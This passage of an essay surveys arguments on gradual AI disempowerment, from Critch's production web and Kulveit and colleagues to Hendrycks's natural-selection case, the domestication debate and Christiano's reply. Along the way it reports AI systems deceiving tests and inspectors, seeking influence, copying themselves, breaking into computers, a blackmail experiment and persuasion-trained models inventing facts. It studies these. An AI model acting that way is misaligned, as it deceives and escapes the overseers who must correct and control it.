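One reader of his post doubted its assumption that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against firms that automate. If inefficient firms lose business only slowly, the control loop is weak, and governments have more time to act. Another reader agreed with the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the main danger still comes from AI systems with their own aims.

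The production web scenario also relies on more than competition. Competition explains how the companies become indispensable, but the ending is fatal partly because their objectives, which are opaque networks that people trained on productive business practices, turn out to be indifferent to human survival. Under the replacement test, if the systems gave up authority when told to, the governments in version 1c would avoid a war with the companies but would still face the anger of people who lived off the companies' products.

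*TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI by Critch and Russell (2023), files the story under "diffusion of responsibility", meaning harm for which no single group is mainly accountable. In their version, the companies learned their objectives by imitating human business leaders, so they pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status. Critch and Russell also describe pressure from trading partners rather than rivals. Fast companies prefer to deal with other fast companies, so a firm that keeps people in charge may lose its suppliers as well as its customers.

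Carlsmith found it hard to see why people would fail to correct a harmful system that did not resist them. *TASRA* suggests an answer by analogy with ants that feed on acacia trees. Some of these ants lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding the trees. The tree does not have to fight the ants, because they would starve without it. If people came to rely on automated companies for food and power in the same way, they might see the harm clearly and still be unable to stop it without losing those supplies.

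In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, trading programs from many companies drove down American share prices and wiped out about a trillion dollars within minutes, though no single company was to blame. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses it as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because the crash was sudden but the shift to automated trading had taken years. The crash shows that programs can together cause a disaster that none of them was built to cause. But people could still reverse it, and prices rebounded in less than half an hour.

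Chin describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many agents and complicated chains of cause and effect, and sudden loss of control as caused by a single capable AI. He notes that gradual loss of control is hard in practice to prevent at its source, because the source is an AI system that is good at many kinds of work, and most people want such a system.

### Why institutions have served people

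Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but that nothing guarantees this. In their account, people keep these systems serving their interests explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought. If the systems come to depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. The systems also affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if all these systems drift away from human interests together, people may lose the power to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

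Buying a cup of coffee is the main example of the implicit kind of influence. Someone can buy it because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas did the work, mostly for their own benefit. The buyer has money mostly because other people will pay for the buyer's work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Firms therefore have a reason to make what people want even if their directors care only about profit.

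If AI systems did the work, the money now paid to workers would go elsewhere, unless governments redistributed it on an unprecedented scale. Strikes would lose their force because employers would have substitutes, and an industry that most people were ashamed to work in could recruit as many AI workers as it wanted. Earlier machines didn't have this effect because they took over narrow tasks and people moved to others. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but someone has to know which calculation to do. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI could learn to do that too, along with most of the work people might move to next.

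They list four incentives for firms to replace people with AI. The first is competitive pressure, since a firm that insists on close human oversight may decide too slowly to survive. The second is scale, because a person takes years to train and can't be copied, whereas a company can run another copy of a program for the price of the computing power. The third is the law, which adds minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions to the cost of a worker but few comparable costs to an AI system. The fourth, which they call anticipatory disinvestment, starts before AI can do the job. If people expect software to take over a trade, fewer of them learn it and fewer employers teach it, so the software soon faces weaker human competition.

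This last incentive matters most for whether people could reverse the change. In the freight example, hardly anyone still remembered how to price a load. A government could order companies to bring back human managers, but training them would take years.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live well, even better than before, but their share of influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich by ordinary measures.

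People could grow richer and still afford less land if their share of spending fell, as some invented figures show. Suppose an economy spends 100 units a year, and people decide how to spend 70 of them. The economy then grows to 2,000 units, mostly by building computers and power stations for AI systems, while people's spending doubles to 140. They now direct 7% of spending instead of 70%. They could still buy twice as much of anything whose price had not changed. But the supply of land is fixed, and if its price rose in line with the whole economy, it would cost 20 times as much. People could then afford a tenth as much land as before.

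Food and housing could therefore become unaffordable while entertainment became almost free. Suppliers might also stop maintaining things that only people need, because AI customers would pay more for other things. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

The milder outcome is harder to judge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people stay numerous and prosperous but have no real say in the direction of civilisation. It treats the loss as permanent only if they also lose every realistic means of regaining influence. On that view, a falling share of spending is a warning sign, but people who could still vote to tax AI companies and enforce the tax would not yet have lost control.

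Culture would change in a similar way. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so those that ruined the people who held them tended to die out. Ideas that AI systems create and pass on to one another could survive even if they ruined people. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", the volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and social media posts about Sydney went into the training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in systems from other companies. They compare human culture in such a future to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are flourishing but have little influence on the states around them.

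*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, raises the concern that in everyday work, teams of people and AI systems could outcompete people working alone but produce work that expresses different values from those the people would have expressed by themselves. If such teams win on speed or quality, more and more important work could drift away from human values, even though people took part in all of it.

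### Taxes, armies and lighter rules

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, argue that this need is much of the reason modern states respond to their citizens. A state that wants skilled workers and a willing army has reasons to build schools and grant rights. Even a dictator depends on police, who may refuse orders to shoot.

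If AI systems produced most of a country's output, the government would raise most of its money from their profits and have less reason to care whether its citizens were educated, healthy or content. Countries that live off oil, known as *rentier states*, are a partial comparison. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people in such countries live in abject poverty. That is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little say in politics. The comparison therefore gives more reason to fear relative disempowerment than destitution. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a state's source of money evidently doesn't determine by itself how much say its citizens have.

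Paying everyone an income out of taxes on AI would let people keep buying things, but it might weaken their position with the state, because they would depend on it for their living while it no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the remedy for an economy that has stopped serving people works only as long as the state still serves them.

States compete much as firms do, but they can also lose wars. A country that leaves military planning to people may fear a neighbour that hands it to AI. Critch's post includes two stories about rival countries that each have a system to detect enemy attacks. In one story, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, officers read the warnings and have public orders to retaliate. In both, one system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone. The officers are no safeguard against a malfunction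 if they always act on the warning, but people don't always do so. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm, although his instructions were to treat it as real.

States also compete for business. In version 1c of the production web, countries with lighter rules attract the automated companies. If some countries gave up the benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the strongest economies might end up in the countries where people had the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 study of how competition shapes states, in which MacInnes and colleagues concluded that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

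Governments have some reasons to automate that don't depend on rivals. Software is cheaper than officials and works at night, and if it stays under control, it doesn't take bribes, build its own power base or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. A ruler with no enemies might want such a civil service just as much. The state could then come to do without its people even without competition, but AI would control it only if the ruler could no longer overrule the systems either.

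### Why people might fail to stop it

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI profits to help pay for human work. They expect these measures to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more money a rule costs a company, the more the company gains by evading it, and the companies that gain most from automation can afford to lobby against the rules and influence public opinion. Rules in a single country also drive business to other countries. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

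Governments have cooperated on a similar problem before. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in refrigerators and air conditioners might destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase them out, although any country could have gained by letting others bear the cost. But manufacturers could switch to other gases and keep selling refrigerators. An agreement to keep people in charge of companies would require every country to give up some growth for as long as it lasted, and to give up more as AI improved.

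By 2024, Critch had become very pessimistic. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he put the chance of extinction through losing control of one of the first artificial general intelligences (AGI), systems with broadly human-level abilities, at about 35%. He added a further 50% for "industrial dehumanization", a slower process in which people cede control and die out as industry stops needing them. These are personal estimates, supported by detailed scenarios rather than measurements.

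Competition is only part of Critch's reason for the 50%. He also expects an increasingly powerful fraction of people to be content for machines to replace humanity. One commenter replied that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction, so the hard part would be agreeing that it was coming and what to do about it. A better forecast might be enough to save people if the commenter is right and it comes while they still have the power to act on it, but not if Critch is right about what people will want.

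### The argument in six premises

The argument for selection-driven control has six premises. If all six hold for enough important institutions, the result is AI control.

| | Premise | Later section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Institutions differ in how much they delegate to AI. | How strongly firms and states are selected, and whether reliance on AI pays |
| 2 | Those that delegate more do better. | How strongly firms and states are selected, and whether reliance on AI pays |
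| 3 | Doing better gives them a larger share of resources, or leads others to copy them. | How fast competition could shift control; How strongly firms and states are selected, and whether reliance on AI pays |
| 4 | Human oversight becomes a cost, so institutions that drop it gain a further advantage. | The AI laboratories as a test of both explanations |
| 5 | Institutions stop depending on people's labour, thought and money. | People keep control if AI systems do what their owners want |
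| 6 | People fail to agree to stop or reverse the process. | The AI laboratories as a test of both explanations |

Premise 4 could be false even if premise 2 is true. A hospital might do much better with AI that reads scans, and better still if a doctor checks the doubtful ones. Competition would then favour hospitals that kept their doctors. The argument works only if, in some important fields, checking costs more than the mistakes it prevents, as in the version of the freight example where customers took the first reasonable answer.

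Premise 5 requires very capable AI. While institutions still need people for some essential task, those people can bargain, and a strike by a few thousand of them might be enough to win concessions. Kulveit and colleagues say that their argument requires no sudden leap in AI, and they are right that many small advances could be enough, but those advances have to continue. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including theirs, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stopped halfway, institutions might rely heavily on AI for decades and still need people.

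*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI system with no competitors could cause the same loss of human influence while trying to promote human welfare, because such a goal gives the system little reason not to take away people's power to overrule it. If so, people would have to make sure that AI systems valued this power even if competition were under control. The six premises do not cover the aims of AI systems, but the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition would shape those aims too, by favouring selfish systems.

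## Competition produces AI systems that seek power

In Carlsmith's account, the unwanted aim behind a seizure of power comes from how developers train and test their systems. Dan Hendrycks and some biologists argue that competition could also breed AI systems that gain influence, much as it bred animals that fight over territory. If they are right, the two explanations are connected, because competition would produce the systems that later seize power.

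### Selection among institutions and selection among AI systems

When Birch lost its customers to Alder, both companies had equally capable software, and competition decided which company grew. Selection can also happen among the AI systems themselves. Some versions end up running in more places than others because companies copy them, keep them or build on them.

Suppose fifty freight companies each buy one of two dispatch programs that do the job equally well. One keeps its records in a standard format, so a company can replace it over a weekend. The other uses its own format and takes a year to replace. When a cheaper program occasionally comes on the market, companies with the standard format switch to it, while the others keep what they have because switching would take too long. Ten years later, nearly all the original programs still in use are the kind that is hard to replace. No company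 wanted this, and all fifty may be the same size as before.

The two kinds of selection can also work against each other. A company stuck with an old program pays more than it needs to, so it may lose business to companies that can still switch. If it fails quickly, its program disappears with it. But copying a program takes minutes, while a company can take years to fail, so a program that is bad for its owners could spread widely first.

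### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which he calls variation, retention and differential fitness. He also argues that evolution doesn't need genes, and supports this with the Price equation, which describes how a trait changes in a population without referring to biology.

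*Variation* means that the individuals in a population differ. Hendrycks expects many AI systems rather than one, because armies, companies and private users want different things and will adapt systems to their own purposes. He adds that a varied group of systems usually makes better decisions than a single system, which gives people another reason to run several.

*Retention* means that each generation resembles the one before. A developer may copy an old system and adjust it, or train a new system to imitate it. Even a developer who starts from scratch reuses designs, data and training environments that worked last time. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with a browser built on the same technology as its rival, Google's Chrome, so Chrome's features spread without biological reproduction.

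*Differential fitness* means that some variants spread faster than others. Useful systems will attract more users, but so will systems that only appear useful. Hendrycks points out that people who try to reward AI for true answers in practice reward answers they believe are true. He also expects systems that are hard to switch off to outlast those that are easy to switch off, as with the dispatch programs. He expects power-seeking to help a system spread, because a system with more influence and resources can do more for its owner and put pressure on people to keep using it.

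His best-known example concerns the limits that companies put on their AI agents. A responsible company tells its agent not to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has all the first agent's options and some extra ones, so it will tend to do better.

An agent that worries only about getting caught has an advantage over a law-abiding one when enforcement is weak. Suppose a freight agent can save £1,000 a trip by cutting a driver's rest breaks. If inspectors catch one such trip in fifty and fine the company £20,000, cheating costs £400 a trip on average, and the agent that cheats comes out £600 ahead. If inspectors caught one trip in ten, cheating would cost £2,000 a trip on average, and the law-abiding agent would do better. Governments can strengthen enforcement, but an agent that was good at hiding the missed breaks would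 bring the detection rate down again, and Hendrycks expects competition to favour that skill too.

None of this requires an AI system to be selfish in the ordinary sense. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads the individual's own information, often at others' expense. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal, the fluke's next host, will eat it. The fluke doesn't intend this, but its ancestors spread because they happened to affect ants in this way. By this definition, he says, an AI system that takes over a person's job is often behaving selfishly without meaning to.

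That definition is very broad. It would cover Alder's truthful system, which took over the work of pricing loads and would have handed it back if anyone had asked. It would also cover the dispatch program with the odd format, which made no choices and so cannot have chosen anything in order to gain power. People could find a world full of such programs hard to reverse, but the programs would not lie to them or lock them out when they tried. The more frightening parts of Hendrycks's account involve systems that would. For those parts to hold, selection must produce systems that resist on purpose, which is a stronger claim than that it favours systems that are awkward to remove.

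Evolution has produced generous animals as well as ruthless ones. Hendrycks thinks the mechanisms usually used to explain that generosity could lead AI systems to cooperate with each other and leave people out. Animals return favours, but people would have little to offer systems far more capable than themselves, and people rarely bargain with ravens. Animals help their relatives, but people are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Groups whose members cooperate can beat groups whose members don't, but an AI group would gain nothing by including people who slowed it down.

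Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that the process has begun. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could read. AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go by playing millions of games, but nobody could read its reasons in the same way. Developers then moved on to language models, whose abilities sometimes surprised them. At each step, he argues, people lost some understanding and control because developers were competing to build better systems. This history supports his claim that developers will give up safety properties for performance. But developers chose each of these changes because the new systems worked better, and the changes do not show that selection has favoured systems that want anything for themselves.

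Hendrycks's view makes the replacement test harder to apply. Even if harmless systems replaced all the existing ones, the unwanted traits could appear and spread again as companies adapted the new systems and copied whichever did best. A single replacement would only delay the problem, and people would have to keep removing harmful variants for as long as competition lasted. Hendrycks draws this conclusion himself when he says that some developers could succeed in building altruistic systems and still lose to developers who built less altruistic ones. Under the competition test, much of the danger disappears, although any existing selfish systems would remain.

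### Influence-seeking inside the training process

In the second half of *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano describes a similar kind of selection that happens during training, before a product goes on sale. Developers try out an enormous number of ways of behaving and keep those that score best. Once some of these involve understanding the world and making plans, Christiano argues, a system that wanted influence for its own purposes would score as well as one that simply wanted to do the job. It would need to score well to be deployed.

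He worried that a great many goals would lead a system to seek influence (instrumental convergence), whereas developers intend only a narrow set of goals. He did not claim to know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Developers could try to test for them, but if a clever system could fool the test, the systems that passed would include those best at hiding that they seek influence.

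Christiano expected such systems to be helpful at first. They would make money for their owners and give sensible advice, so people would consult them more. Occasionally one would fail in public, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, and people would deal with it. Eventually people might depend on so many systems that they could not recover if a large number failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then start a chain of failures, because each system that stopped cooperating would give the others less reason to keep cooperating.

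This argument requires that some of the candidate systems seek influence. It does not require rival companies or many generations of systems, since a single developer with no competitors could produce an influence-seeking system in one round of training. Hendrycks's argument could explain how such systems became common, since it allows a trait to start small and grow over many generations.

### The comparison with domestication

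Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that much follows from this. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, since dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient breeds, largely by killing aggressive dogs or stopping them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses a definition of natural selection broad enough to include dog breeding, but draws a conclusion that is true only of selection in the wild.

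Boudry and Friederich rely on a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He compares populations on several scales, such as how faithfully offspring copy their parents and how much an individual's success depends on its own features rather than luck. Typical Darwinian populations change in small steps, and their family lines stay mostly separate. AI systems often change in large jumps because engineers redesign them, and their family lines mix because developers borrow freely from each other. But the scale that matters most to Boudry and Friederich is whether somebody with foresight chooses which variants continue.

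Boudry and Friederich judge whether AI systems are domesticated by the standard criterion for animals, which is whether people control their reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. By this criterion, AI systems were fully domesticated when Boudry and Friederich wrote. People at OpenAI decided what to build, test and release, so GPT-5 did not come from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. If developers reject systems that deceive or disobey, selection will work against those traits.

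Boudry and Friederich claim that the traits that spread will be those that the people in charge select for, and that there is no general reason for these to include selfishness or a desire for power. They do not claim that this makes AI safe. An army could breed AI systems for killing, just as people have bred dogs for fighting, and both would count as domesticated.

One objection is that a clever system might work out which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that only an already selfish system would have a reason to do this, so the objection assumes what Hendrycks set out to prove. They are right that selection does not explain where the first selfish system comes from. But training could produce one by accident, as Christiano feared, and from then on the breeders' tests would favour systems that hide their selfishness over those that show it.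 Boudry and Friederich accept that such catastrophes are possible, but they don't count them as Darwinian unless the selfishness builds up over many generations.

They also consider whether market competition might defeat the breeders' intentions, and point to aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer while companies and countries competed. Airlines advertise their safety records, and Pan Am went bankrupt after the 1988 bombing of one of its aircraft over Lockerbie exposed failures in its security. Competition rewarded safety in these industries because customers wanted it and regulators required it. The comparison is weaker where the people harmed are not the customers. Airline passengers are harmed when a plane crashes, but a company that buys an AI sales agent may lose nothing if the agent misleads the public.

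Boudry and Friederich themselves mention two further differences. AI has so many uses that regulators may struggle to foresee how it will fail, whereas a nuclear reactor can fail in a fairly small number of known ways. Engineers also do not understand the inner workings of AI systems the way they understand those of aircraft. Boudry and Friederich compare these engineers to farmers before modern genetics, who could choose the best potatoes without knowing why they were the best and sometimes found that a new variety was poisonous.

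Boudry and Friederich concede that they would expect AI systems to seek dominance and fight attempts to switch them off if the systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations. They call this *going feral*, the term for domestic animals that return to breeding on their own. They add that very intelligent feral systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to chance. This would make the process less Darwinian, but there is no obvious reason it would be safer for people.

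### The exchange over evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the argument in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They define "evolvable AI" as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish *breeder* scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. This is similar to the distinction between domesticated and feral AI, but the three think AI is closer to the dangerous, feral side than Boudry and Friederich do.

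The press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives one reason to worry about how fast AI could evolve. An AI system could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design, whereas animals can't pass on learning through their genes and their species have to wait for lucky mutations. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the article also suggests that a language model could work out which abilities it needed to survive and then find code that supplied them, much as bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. Boudry and Friederich argue that this kind of borrowing between lineages makes AI development less like textbook evolution, but as with bacteria, it can still produce something very hard to kill.

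Boudry replied to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a version of which appeared in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. He agreed that Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, was a real example of an ecosystem. It has produced parasites, and parasites of those parasites, without anyone selecting for them, but it runs in a sealed environment. He disagreed that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI coding agents rewrite their own code, was a step towards an ecosystem. Its agents get to produce successors mainly by scoring well on coding tests that people chose, so Boudry counts it as breeding.

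The article's main objection to the analogy with farm animals was that breeders select animals for traits like fur and milk, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which may affect it. Boudry answered that people have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades, and that the best ones now far outplay any grandmaster but are no harder to control. This is weak evidence because, as Boudry and Friederich noted in their own paper, a chess program does not know what it is or how it affects the world. They expect developers to build systems that do, because such systems will be more powerful.

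Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argued that nobody is in charge of breeding once developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then copy and modify the model, and hobbyists, companies and criminals will all select for different things. Boudry compared this to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and dogs without a central plan. He suggested that such varied preferences would make it less likely that all AI systems would turn out selfish. That seems right for traits on which users disagree, but it doesn't help with traits that nearly every user's choices favor, such as seeming more useful than the system is, and these are the traits that worry Hendrycks.

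Boudry accepted that some people will breed AI systems to hold attention or to attack others. He compared them to tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be addictive. He argued that the harm is real but comes from the companies' pursuit of profit, and that calling the cigarettes selfish would add nothing. Blaming the companies does not reduce the danger much, because people are still worse off if companies breed AI systems that manipulate them for profit. But it does affect the remedy, because a government can regulate a tobacco company more easily than a virus.

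He also thought it plausible that some AI systems would eventually go feral, by accident or through malice. Attempts to wipe them out could make matters worse by leaving only the most resistant systems, as antibiotics can do with bacteria. But he expected a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. Parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct, and well-behaved AI systems could help hunt down the feral ones.

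In July, PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's case as a letter, "Domesticated, not feral", together with a reply. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, governments should act on the worst outcome that experts consider possible. They repeated that even careful breeding can go wrong, because developers can test only how a system behaves, and a rare, disastrous failure may never show up in the tests. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being told to, and experiments in which systems broke into other computers and installed copies there.

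Those experiments remove one of the barriers between a breeder scenario and an ecosystem scenario. Müller and colleagues acknowledged that the ability had not evolved. For selection to take over, the copies would also have to differ in ways that their own copies inherited, and survive long enough, despite people's efforts to delete them, for the better copiers to become more common.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objected that the precautionary principle takes account of the risks of a new technology but not the harm of doing without it. For example, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine during the pandemic because of rare blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots. On testing, he replied that breeders have nearly always judged animals by what they could see. Müller and colleagues could answer that a dog that turns vicious bites a few people before somebody stops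 it, while software running in thousands of companies could do far more harm in that time.

Boudry's deeper objection is that deception requires something to gain. A moth with false eyes on its wings deceives birds in the biological sense, because the pattern spread by helping the moth's ancestors survive. He argued that a language model has no such stake in misleading readers, since its future doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it. He thinks models produce sinister text because they learned from human writing, in which characters in sinister situations lie. The blackmail experiment counts somewhat against this explanation, since Claude Opus 4 misbehaved more often when it stated that the situation was real.

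One reader of the essay replied that OpenAI's agents had already shown otherwise when they attacked Hugging Face in July. The attack is good evidence that AI systems can break out of a test environment and cause damage without malice. But it was over within days, and there is no sign that the agents produced descendants that inherited whatever made the attack work, so it is poor evidence of evolution.

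By the end of the exchange, both sides agreed that governments should ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also want all reproduction of AI systems to be under central human control, which would be hard to reconcile with publishing model weights. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, added that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody says how to measure it. They proposed assessing the risk of the whole system around a model, because a model that is harmless alone might be able to evolve when people connect it to tools and let it modify its successors.

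### Models trained to win an audience

The domestication argument leaves open what happens when people do the selecting and still get traits they would not have asked for. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small language models, Qwen and Llama, in simulated contests for customers, votes and attention. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

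For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote competing versions of a message. Another language model played twenty people with different life stories, who each commented on two versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the first model further on the version that most of them chose. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the comments. Finally, they tested the trained model against the original on 1,024 new items for each task, and a third language model checked the messages for faults.

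Training usually helped the models win. After training with the second method, Qwen's posts beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, and Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of the time. In most cases the faults also increased. The table gives the percentage of messages with each fault before and after training with the second method.

| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
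|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

The faults were often small, made-up details. Qwen and Llama had instructions to stay truthful, but one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. In another example, a model writing a post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, raised the death toll from 78 to 80.

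El and Zou's abstract makes the results sound more dramatic. It reports that a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. That is accurate for Qwen's posts, but the increase was from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, and disinformation in Llama's posts fell by more than a quarter. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from one training method and the second from the other. The abstract's two election figures come from different models. Deceptive marketing changed very little, with Qwen going from about nine misleading pitches in 1,024 to about thirteen.

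El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described by age, income and education instead of life stories. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches increased again, by 19% and 18% on average. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. They also asked real people to choose between sales pitches written by Llama before and after training, and people preferred the later version in 520 of 925 comparisons. This shows that training made the pitches more persuasive to people as well as to language models. Most of the winning pitches contained nothing false, so the result doesn't show that people like being misled.

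The experiment gives the domestication argument some support, since the audience got more of what it chose. But the audience could not check the claims, so the model faced no penalty for inventing details, even though nobody in the experiment wanted disinformation. El and Zou suggest that the effect might be smaller with real users, who know things the message leaves out and can punish a liar. Whether the freight agent gained by cutting rest breaks depended on the same condition. When lies are hard to detect, buyers can unintentionally select for dishonest systems.

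It also weakens Boudry's claim that nothing about a model's future depends on whether people believe it. El and Zou trained each new version of the model on the messages that won, so a habit of inventing details could spread if those details helped messages win. But each message was a separate task, and winning brought the model no money, larger role or protection from being replaced. The results are therefore evidence that competition can favour deception, one of the traits Hendrycks predicted, but not that it favours systems that seek power.

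To test for that, an experimenter would have to let success bring lasting authority, such as a larger budget or a say over which model came next, and see whether the winners began to pursue that authority at the expense of the task. The experimenter would also need to vary the number of competitors, since El and Zou varied the models' training but not the amount of competition.

When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task through the company's own service, OpenAI rejected the job because it does not allow that kind of training on election content. They found no similar limit on training models to sell products or win attention. The rejection also protected only OpenAI's model. Qwen and Llama have published weights, so anyone with a modest computing budget can train them to win votes.

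## People keep control if AI systems do what their owners want

Paul Christiano doubts the six-premise argument's assumption that people lose control of institutions once those institutions stop depending on human labour, thought and money. He argued that a firm could run without human workers and still serve its owners, provided the AI systems running it were trying to do what the owners wanted. He made this case to Critch in 2021, in an exchange of comments under the post that introduced the production web.

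### Where the profits go

Critch wrote that the companies in his story aim, loosely speaking, to maximise production. Christiano asked why any company would have that aim if its systems were aligned with its shareholders. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, trade with the other automated companies and produce as efficiently as they did, then pay the proceeds to its shareholders or spend them as the shareholders wished. He asked Critch to name the decision at which such a company would start doing something else.

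Alder, the freight company whose software sends quotes without review, illustrates Christiano's point. Competition explains why Alder answers customers in seconds and buys more lorries, but not how its owners use the profit, which they could spend on more lorries, a hospital or a yacht. He granted that competition makes firms produce and invest a great deal, and that in the extreme case one could predict roughly everything the machines would do. Even then, people could use the returns in different ways.

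The ending of the production web, in which the machines keep getting new factories and electricity while farmland and oxygen run out, puzzled Christiano for the same reason. If the systems cared about their owners, he would expect them to work as hard at securing oxygen as at securing electricity. He also thought that the argument, if it worked, would apply equally to people trading with each other. Critch partly agreed, and thought people were already on a slippery slope, since many workers feel that their employers use them for ends they don't share. Christiano replied that the economy serves some people better than others, but that this doesn't show that firms are failing their shareholders.

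His reply shows that the argument protects only owners. Someone who owns no shares and has lost their job to the software gets nothing from a perfectly aligned Alder unless the owners are generous or a government taxes them. Even shareholders may do badly if the system's target is the share price. As one commenter pointed out, a company can raise its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live, by trapping customers who are also shareholders, or by ruining a rival in which they also hold shares. Christiano would call such a system misaligned, because he was asking about what owners want, not the share price. But a board might well give its software that target because a share price is easy to measure.

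### What it costs to care about people

Firms that spend nothing on people can reinvest everything, so they might gradually crowd out firms that do spend on people. Christiano thought this effect was far too small to matter, and cited the researcher Carl Shulman. In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), Shulman imagined two civilisations that start to colonise space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because wanting good lives at the destination need not stop them from expanding at close to the maximum speed.

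Christiano calculated that if people on average save 99% of their income and one owner saves only 95%, that owner's share of the world's wealth will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. In a simple model where wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved, the owner's wealth grows about 6,900-fold over that period, so the share falls by only a little under a third. At 3% growth a year, the economy would take more than three centuries to grow 10,000-fold.

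The result depends on owners saving nearly everything. Christiano noted that people currently save only about 25% of the world's income. In the same simple model, an owner who kept saving 25% while others saved 99% would end up about ten times richer, but with roughly a thousandth of their former share. That looks very much like what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Christiano would probably answer that taxes typically move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little. Countries with low taxes might increase their share, but he expected this to happen even more slowly, and to matter much less than what countries seize from each other in wars.

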